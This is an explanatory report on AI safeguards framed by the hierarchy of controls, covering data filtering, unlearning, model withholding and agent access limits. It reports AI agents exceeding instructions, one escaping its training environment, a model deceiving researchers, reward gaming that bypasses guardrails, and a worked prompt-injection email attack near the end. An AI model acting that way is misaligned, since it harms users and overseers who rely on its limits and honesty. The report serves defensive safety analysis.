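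For the agent, elimination is technically simple but often defeats the purpose, since many people want an agent so that it can book a trip or update a website. The choice is then mostly between the middle levels. Having a person approve every action is a weaker barrier than it may look, because, as Wayne describes, developers who confirm a harmless command many times a day learn to press "y" without thinking. He suggests making them type the database's full name, so that a habitual answer is wrong and blocks the action. He found that people could reasonably classify this as either an engineering or an administrative control.

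Companion chat is different because harm can build up slowly. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. Over several months and many separate chats, ChatGPT had given him harmful advice and instructions and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. They observe that developers test many safeguards on short conversations, although the most severe harms may develop gradually. A filter that judges one message at a time may be a poor fit for this hazard, even though the hierarchy ranks it above a staff member who reads the whole history.

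A developer that says it does not offer companion chat to children may have removed the function for everyone, which eliminates the hazard, or only for minors. In the second case, it has to work out who is a minor, so its protection is only as good as its age check.

PPE is the level that fits AI least well. Wayne had difficulty with it because the hierarchy protects people from machines, while software engineers often want to protect machines from people. Anything placed between a user and a program is also usually software, so it is hard to distinguish from an engineering control. In the table, the public, website owners and families have to take the measures at this level, though they did not build the system and may not know they need protection from it.

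### Safeguards that are hard to place

Unlearning would count as elimination if it erased the knowledge from the model. The Frontier Model Forum groups it with data filtering because both limit what a model is capable of, but warns that users may be able to reverse unlearning with modest effort, through particular prompts or a little extra training. If the knowledge comes back that easily, it was still in the model behind a barrier, so under the rule such unlearning belongs at the engineering level.

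Anyone who can retrain a model can teach it material that its developer filtered out. Data filtering is still more than a barrier, because the attacker has to find the missing knowledge elsewhere and bring it in. In the workshop, getting past a barrier is like opening a locked drum of solvent, while retraining a filtered model is like buying a new drum. The distinction is less clear when a model can work out the missing facts from related material, which the Frontier Model Forum considers possible after either data filtering or unlearning.

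Automatic blocking and human review can use the same classifier but belong at different levels. If the classifier automatically stops a dangerous answer, it works like an interlock that cuts power when someone opens a machine, which OSHA lists as an engineering control. If it alerts an employee, it works like a smoke detector, which OSHA classes as a warning and therefore as an administrative control. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as mainly a way to detect and escalate problems, which reduces risk only if a timely response follows.

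Timing matters most with agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three established methods of safety analysis to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. It finds that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid response ineffective. If an agent deletes a database in two seconds, a reviewer who reads the alert an hour later can only help with the repair. Wayne leaves recovery out of the hierarchy, which is about preventing harm, so backups do not get a level either.

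Identity checks combine several mechanisms, which can belong at different levels. A company that tells unverified users to stay away from a tool is using an administrative control, since NIOSH puts limiting access to hazardous areas in that category. If the software will not open the tool without a verified account, the check works more like a lock and belongs at the engineering level. Wayne makes the same distinction between a policy against connecting to a live system and not giving junior staff the keys. A box that users tick to say they are over 18 is administrative, because it depends on them answering honestly.

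Even a reliable identity check doesn't block a verified user who wants to cause harm. It can only deter them by letting the developer know who they are. This deterrence is an administrative control because it depends on the user deciding not to take the risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that people can pass checks with stolen identities, in which case the developer's records identify the wrong person.

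Both main lists of AI safeguards omit security for model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. Ziosi and colleagues put security outside their scope, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves out measures that protect models or their safeguards from compromise. Anyone who stole the weights would have the hazard itself, so under the rule, encryption and isolated computers are still engineering-level safeguards, while policies on which employees may handle the weights are administrative.

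Other safeguards also depend on protecting the weights from theft. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or staff review, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model, because its weights are public. The copy still lacks any information the developer left out of the training data, at least until someone adds it.

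## Can a dangerous capability be kept out of a model or removed from it?

Feakins and colleagues argued that developers cannot design dangerous capabilities out of a model completely, because there is too much training data. Experiments published since 2025 partly support this. No filter has caught everything, but some have lowered a model's scores on specialised knowledge to about the level of guessing, with little damage to its other abilities. Removing knowledge that a model has already learned is much less effective, because a little more training usually brings it back. Data filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it.

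### How data filtering works

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when developers adjust its parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Filtering removes some of that text before pretraining begins.

The developer first has to define what to keep out. "Biology that would help make a weapon" is too vague for software to apply, so researchers usually start from examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used 24,453 scientific papers on topics related to biological threats, and 66,360 on general biology for contrast.

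The next step is to score every document. Running a large AI model over the whole collection would take too much computation, so O'Brien and colleagues used two stages. A simple program searched for 6,178 technical terms and approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the main collection. A small classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain the targeted material. Even when they used both stages throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

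The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which a document is removed. With a threshold of 0.5, this filter removed 2% of the documents in the last phase of training. O'Brien and colleagues preferred 0.0105, which removed about 5%, because they would rather lose harmless documents than miss dangerous ones.

Finally, the developer trains the model and tests it on the target subject and everything else. To measure the filter's effect, researchers also need to train a second model on the unfiltered data, which makes the work expensive. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* were done under a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it takes so much money and time, and that the companies that could afford it reveal little about how they train their models.

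### Missed documents and wrongly removed ones

Suppose a filter screens one million documents, of which 1,000 are dangerous. With a low threshold for flagging, it catches 98% of the dangerous documents but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. With a high threshold, it catches 80% of the dangerous documents and flags only 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
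| Dangerous documents removed | 980 | 800 |
| Dangerous documents missed | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless documents removed | 49,950 | 4,995 |
| Dangerous share of everything removed | 1.9% | 13.8% |

Dangerous documents are so rare that most of what either version removes is harmless. In one test, the keyword list from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the target documents, and 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. But more than a third of all documents in that test were targets. They are much rarer in ordinary web text, so the 44% figure would probably be far lower there.

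Even a few missed documents can matter. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately corrupted some of their filter's labels and found that a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text helped, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the dangerous text but leaves some harmless text for the model to learn from. However, it also made the model somewhat worse at everything.

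A filter's score on labelled examples can also mislead. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study for Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A large model following written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier, the model trained on the filtered data answered dangerous questions slightly better than one trained without any filter. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from the artificial ones. A developer therefore can't judge a filter properly until it has trained a model on the filtered data.

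### What filtering does to a model's knowledge

O'Brien and Chen both measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge that is harmless in itself. Rathi and Radford removed medical knowledge rather than dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

| Study | Largest model | Data removed | Target knowledge | Other abilities |
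|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues (strictest filter) | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4% of documents in the main phase, 9.4% in the last | 43% to 35% correct with options shown together; 36% to 24% with each answer scored separately | Average score 56.1% to 55.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Documents scoring above 0.939 | 33.7% to 30.8% correct | No significant drop |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Individual tokens judged medical | Near chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Biology slightly worse, other subjects unchanged |

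Guessing would score about 25% on the multiple-choice WMDP questions. The filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than that when it was not given the answer options together. It did better when it was given them together, perhaps because the options contain hints. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

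Anthropic's result is weaker than its headline figure of a 33% reduction suggests. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered model 5.8, so filtering removed a third of a small advantage. The result is also little evidence of how the same filter would affect a model with extensive knowledge of weapons.

Rathi and Radford got larger effects by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents that still picked up some French because a few of those documents quoted French phrases. A document filter has to either discard the whole page or keep the phrase, while a token filter can hide just the phrase. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with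 about one thirtieth for document filtering.

Filtering had more effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, saw the same trend in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn facts specific to a subject, which filtering removes from the training data. This is encouraging, but the leading commercial models are much larger than any of these. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

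### How long a filter survives retraining

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further on the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with text on biological threats. Their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only by methods applied after pretraining.

Filtering adds little to an attacker's computing costs. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing needed to undo the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of retraining could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain. Creating the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000,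 and that material is fairly harmless. It is unknown how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering protects most when the missing knowledge is also hard to find elsewhere.

Other comparisons also favour filtering over unlearning, but by very different margins. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much text after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Their unlearned model needed 13 million tokens to catch up with an unfiltered one, and their filtered models needed 85 to 92 million. The studies used different subjects and model sizes, so none of these ratios is a reliable guide to a new case.

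### Why unlearning tends to suppress knowledge

In one common unlearning method, the developer trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces close to random internal activity, while the activity produced by other text stays the same. Circuit breaking, a related method, redirects the internal activity that harmful text would normally produce.

A low test score after using these methods doesn't mean that the knowledge has gone. When O'Brien and colleagues showed all the answers together, circuit breaking lowered scores on threat-related biology slightly more than filtering did. But they quote an earlier study which concluded that further training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves them almost unchanged.

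The clearest evidence comes from retraining on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on Wikipedia articles, without the threat-related papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the model could answer the biology questions again. The same training did not enable the filtered models to answer them. The articles evidently did not teach the missing biology, so the circuit-broken model must have retained it. A company could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident when adapting the model to its own documents.

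Other tests had similar results. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model at first made much larger errors on medical text than their filtered models did, but its errors fell steeply almost as soon as retraining began. Roland and colleagues tested a third unlearning method and found that a little retraining reversed most of its effect.

Rathi and Radford's explanation is that models do not store each capability in a separate part that a developer could remove. These results support placing such unlearning at the engineering level of the hierarchy. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that its refusal training and classifiers do not change the knowledge stored in the model.

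Training models on false information about the dangerous subject has not worked either. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last phase of training. They found no compelling improvement over filtering alone, and training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology familiarized the models with the subject's concepts, which helped them guess.

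### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Some researchers have tried to make a model store dangerous knowledge in a known set of parameters that they can then delete. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), an early example, researchers marked only 20 tokens linked to virology and directed what a 0.7-billion-parameter model learned from them to a reserved set of parameters. Even after they deleted those parameters and retrained the model on virology, its errors had risen much more on threat-related biology than on general text.

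Shilov and colleagues refined the idea. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. For text labelled as something else, they switched those parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. Unlabelled text could change any of the model's parameters. At the end of training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

This method's main advantage over filtering is that it copes better with labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology documents. With filtering, the whole model learns from those documents. Shilov and colleagues also tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, where it removed Spanish more thoroughly than filtering did whenever some of the Spanish text was unlabelled. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed about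 6% more computing to reach the same general ability. Retraining took 92 million tokens to restore the biology knowledge, as many as after their strictest filter.

Roland and colleagues extended this to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives a model a separate module for each restricted subject, which the developer can switch on or off. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a less common programming language. With accurate labels, the model behaved much like a set of separately filtered models, at about a fifth of the training cost. This could ease the Frontier Model Forum's concern about maintaining several specialised models.

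When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, GRAM limited the model's knowledge of the restricted subjects more than filtering did, but neither method eliminated it. The filtered model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model did after 85% of its training. The GRAM model, with the relevant modules off, did as well as an unfiltered model after 60%. Part of this remaining ability comes from ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which no method should remove.

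GRAM's place in the hierarchy depends on what the developer does with the module. If the developer deletes it before releasing the weights, the released copy no longer contains the knowledge the module held. If the developer keeps it on its own servers and switches it off for most customers, the hazard still exists behind an engineering control, and a thief who copied all the weights would get the module too.

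Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models. It is unclear whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A dangerous subject that overlaps heavily with a useful one may be impossible to separate from it.

### Biological models trained without dangerous viruses

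Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a virus or a protein. Developers typically release the weights of these models, which means they can't rely on classifiers, so filtering the training data has become the usual safeguard.

The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, left out of its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. This weakened its predictions about human viruses, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, also removed viral sequences and dangerous pathogens from its training data, as *Protein Set Transformer* describes. By contrast, AlphaFold 3's web server refuses to make predictions for certain viral proteins, a barrier that works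 only if people use the server.

Later tests showed that filtering Evo 2's training data was an incomplete safeguard. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability with modest retraining. The gains extended to a virus species left out of the retraining data, though much less to more distantly related groups. They also found that, even before retraining, the model's internal activity contained information about how mutations affect human viruses, presumably because it had learned some of the relevant biology from the organisms left in its original training data.

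Wei and colleagues stress that the model's predictive performance remained modest even then and that their results do not show a real-world threat. They also had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not measure how much the filter had reduced the model's capabilities.

Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison by training protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their broadest filter removed every viral protein and its close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. Without viral proteins in the training data, the models gained only 36% of the usual improvement from increased size on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins. The larger filtered models even scored slightly higher on one test of non-viral proteins.

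Most of the loss, however, came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. Performance on some other families barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the average could overestimate the protection.

Retraining restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so data is not much of an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the most dangerous data. Their tests measured predictions about viral proteins, and nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

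### Knowledge that comes back through documents and search

A filtered model can still use information it finds in a document or through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the relevant paper's abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at answering from the supplied text, even when it contained the answer, so it complements filtering. None of the combinations tested withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied documents.

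O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a document could read it without the model's help. This is a fair reply when the document contains the whole answer, but less reassuring when the hard part is understanding the document or combining it with others, which more capable models do better. O'Brien has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as a robust solution, and expects that even aggressive filtering will not remain effective as models improve.

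A very capable model might even work out the missing knowledge for itself. *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* discusses one reply to this objection, which is that withholding the knowledge still helps because the model would need far more computing to recover it, perhaps by processing millions of tokens of virology. Filtering would then make misuse slower and more expensive without preventing it.

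### Toxicity, refusals and other side effects

As Ziosi and colleagues noted, filtering works less well on tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic or otherwise harmful text before training models to behave safely. These models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because technical facts come from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without precise knowledge. Seeing examples of bad behaviour may also help a model learn what to avoid. This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

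Filtering also raises the worry that a model which knows nothing about a dangerous subject won't recognise when to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Their filtered models were also poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse some medical questions and attempt others.

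Standard tests may miss other side effects. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data could change a model's behaviour in ways their benchmarks did not measure. In 2022, OpenAI found that filtering sexual and violent pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2 led the model to produce fewer images of women, because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the pictures that showed them. OpenAI compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training.

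## When do developers withhold a system or substitute a less dangerous one?

Data filtering keeps one subject out of a model, but a developer can also withhold a whole function or the entire model. In the best-known cases, companies did this because they feared misuse, or after a failed safety test, an incident or questions from regulators. Most of these decisions were temporary or applied only to some users.

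People use "holding back" for four different acts, which protect different people.

| Act | What it removes | Who is still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not training a system | Everything that system could have done | Nobody, as far as that system is concerned |
| Not releasing it | Use and misuse by the public | Staff, and anyone its agents can reach from inside the company |
| Withdrawing a function | Harm from that function, for users who lose it | Users who keep it or get past the check |
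| Replacing it with a safer kind | The danger peculiar to the original | Users and others affected by the replacement's own dangers |

### Stopping training

OpenAI halted development of its models twice in 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the first halt came in July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. The second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards and that it expected to pause again. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) links the September pause to a different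 incident, in which an agent escaped its isolated training environment.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, a company spokesperson told Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

In each case the company postponed a hazard to build better barriers around it, much as a workshop might stop the line to fit a guard. The models it had already trained still existed. Decisions never to train a model are harder to count, because companies have little reason to announce them.

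### Training a model but keeping it inside

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The model was expected to improve on GPT-6 Astra mainly in working without human help, so the decision withheld from customers the ability that would have made such behaviour most dangerous.

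Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that many staff no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some want to keep future models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins during training and covers its own use of a model.

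An unreleased model can still do damage, because a model that works as an agent inside a company may have access to the company's code and the internet. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face attack and some of the industry's other worst incidents.

Non-release works much better against misuse. Members of the public can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon unless they steal it or get access some other way. But the model still has the ability to help, so by the rule used here, non-release counts as an engineering-level barrier. It would count as elimination only if the hazard were defined as the public service. Non-release also has a safety drawback, because independent researchers can't look for faults in a model they can't use.

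### Release to selected users

A company can release a model only to customers it selects, an option between keeping it internal and selling it to everyone. In March 2024 OpenAI gave a small group of partners a preview of Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI cited the risk of impersonation and required partners to get the original speaker's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, that it would not make the model generally available. A limited set of partners would use it to defend software.

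Limiting access to selected partners suits a capability that helps attackers and defenders equally, since no version of the model could find flaws only for defenders. Everyone outside the group loses the benefit, including small software projects that also have flaws to fix. Protection then depends on account security, an engineering safeguard, and on the partners' conduct, an administrative one. In *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, Faisal (2026) lists a similar compromise, narrower products with limited outside access, among the options that staff are debating.

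### Ending companion chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) describes claims against the company, including that it contributed to several teenagers' suicides and encouraged violence against family members.

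Character.AI said it made the change because regulators and journalists had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers even if the content filters worked perfectly. If long conversations with an artificial friend are themselves the hazard, a better filter doesn't help much, and the company has to remove the conversations, which the hierarchy calls elimination.

The company withdrew chat only from users it identified as minors, so it also had to introduce new age checks. It offered teenagers Stories instead, interactive fiction in which they choose between paths. This keeps some of the entertainment but loses the free conversation, which some teenagers valued. Suddenly losing a companion could also distress a teenager who had come to rely on it, or send them to a less careful service.

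A year later, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy to arrange a sale, and that it would wind the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared. It attributed the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Those causes go far beyond the loss of teenage chat, so the bankruptcy is poor evidence of how much the withdrawal hurt the company financially.

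### Agreed limits and legislated pacing

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Two proposals from November 2026 are meant to address this by binding all the leading developers.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that developers agree to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, the gap in ability is itself a hazard that training a model to behave well would not remove. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

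The proposal is closer to a statement of intent than a safeguard because, as Constantin points out, it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
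- outside evaluators embedded in the companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- pacing of the most advanced development

AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that the proposed limits include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases.

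The wait would give evaluators time to find problems while the company could still act on them, but it would not remove any hazard by itself, so its value depends on what the evaluators do with those weeks. A government order to stop a training run could prevent a hazard from arising if officials recognised the danger in time.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He considers it infeasible, fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and does not want to give up the benefits. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman likewise call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Under both proposals, therefore, developers would delay creating a hazard only until their barriers were good enough, which is an unusual way to use the hierarchy's levels.

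The plan has met resistance in Washington. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. This worry is reasonable if audits cost a small company as much as a large one, but it doesn't affect whether a waiting period would catch dangerous models. Condon reports that President Trump had already told reporters in September that the US was leading China and so would not be "putting on brakes".

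### Perplexity as the measure

Limits on capability need a way to measure it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a test text of N tokens, the loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities *p* it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

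L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*(actual token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small differences in loss can correspond to very large differences in ability, so it is important to set any limit precisely.

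Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objections are to using it as a limit:

- **It misses later training.** Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.
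- **Companies could game it.** Each company also tests on its own private code, so a score of 0.8 at one may not mean the same as 0.8 at another.
- **It would change what companies do.** If they could not improve pretraining, they would probably use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns may be more dangerous.

The last objection describes a bad substitution, like replacing flammable naphtha with toxic carbon tetrachloride. The objection is worth taking seriously because, according to Mills, more capable models get better at gaming the rewards in reinforcement learning and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score.

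These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan himself says that Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements and tying each limit to progress in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A limit on perplexity may also work better than the obvious alternative, a cap on computing power. In a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that such a cap would miss much of the recent acceleration, which seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

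### Older, smaller and narrower models

The simplest substitute is an earlier version. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and within days the company began restoring the previous version. Users lost any other improvements from the update. But millions of people had already used the older model, so OpenAI knew much more about its faults than a firm usually knows about a new solvent that replaces a hazardous one.

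Developers can also substitute a smaller model. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released a much smaller version, then larger ones in stages, and published the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but the lack of such evidence may mean that the original fear was exaggerated.

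Smaller models are less useful to both attackers and legitimate users. They also make more mistakes, so a company that replaces a capable medical assistant with a smaller one may reduce the risk of misuse but give patients worse advice.

Replacing a general model with a narrow one can keep much of the usefulness for a single task, but it removes only the hazards that come from generality. A system that predicts protein structures can't run a fraud or take over a computer, but it may still be dangerous within its speciality. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) describe reversing a drug-design program's scoring so that it favoured toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The researchers did not make any of them, and turning a design into a weapon would take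 much more work.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing AI agents with Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would include uncertainty estimates in their output. If a doctor asked whether a drug would lower a patient's blood pressure, the system would give a probability. It would have no goal of its own, such as making the patient well, and no means of ordering the drug.

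The substitute is meant to remove the hazard of an AI system that pursues goals against human wishes. Developers would have to give up everything people want agents for, including booking travel and writing software unattended, which is a large commercial sacrifice. The 2025 paper was a research plan, so nobody could yet say how well such a system would perform.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability were too high. This would recover much of the lost usefulness, but developers would be using an agent again, with Scientist AI as an engineering control instead of a substitute.

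Users could undo the substitution too. A programmer could ask the model which action would best achieve some goal, have a script carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. The combination would behave much like an agent, even though the model only answered questions. A system that is excellent at science could also answer a would-be attacker's scientific questions well, so its developer would still need safeguards against misuse.

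## How well do architectural limits and automatic filters protect?

A developer that releases an agent needs barriers around it. Architectural limits fix in advance what the agent can reach, such as which files and servers. Automatic filters check each input, output or action as it occurs and block those that look dangerous. Both belong at the engineering level of the hierarchy because neither depends on the user's cooperation. A correctly configured limit holds every time, provided it covers the right thing, whereas a filter makes some mistakes even when it works as designed.

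### Limits on what an agent can reach

Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls architectural limits deterministic, meaning the same attempt always gets the same result, and AI-based detection probabilistic. The most familiar limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run programs without touching anything outside. Network traffic rules control which servers the agent can contact and whether data can leave.

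Developers also try to give an agent only the access its task requires, a principle security engineers call least privilege. An agent that books meetings needs access to a calendar but not to the payroll. Some products let the user grant access to a tool for a single task, and some have a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's passwords.

Tight permissions make agents less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar from the user's inbox every day. If its access expires after each task, the user has to keep renewing it, which defeats much of the agent's purpose.

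### One email task, with and without limits

Suppose a user asks an agent to read their email and answer routine questions. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the agent reads. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

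| Stage of the attack | Agent with full access | Agent with limits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the hidden text | It opens all new mail | It opens mail only from trusted senders |
| It looks for sensitive messages | It can search the whole inbox | It can open only one folder |
| It sends them to the attacker | It can write to any address | It can write only to approved addresses |

The attack needs all three stages, so a limit at any one of them can stop it. Practitioners call the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta", and one proposal is that no agent should have all three at once.

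Each limit also makes the agent less useful. An agent that ignores strangers can't answer a new customer, and neither can one that writes only to approved addresses. A business might therefore let the agent read everything but only draft its replies. Even then, the hidden text could make the agent write a misleading draft, because the limits restrict where information can go but don't stop what the agent reads from influencing what it writes.

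### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

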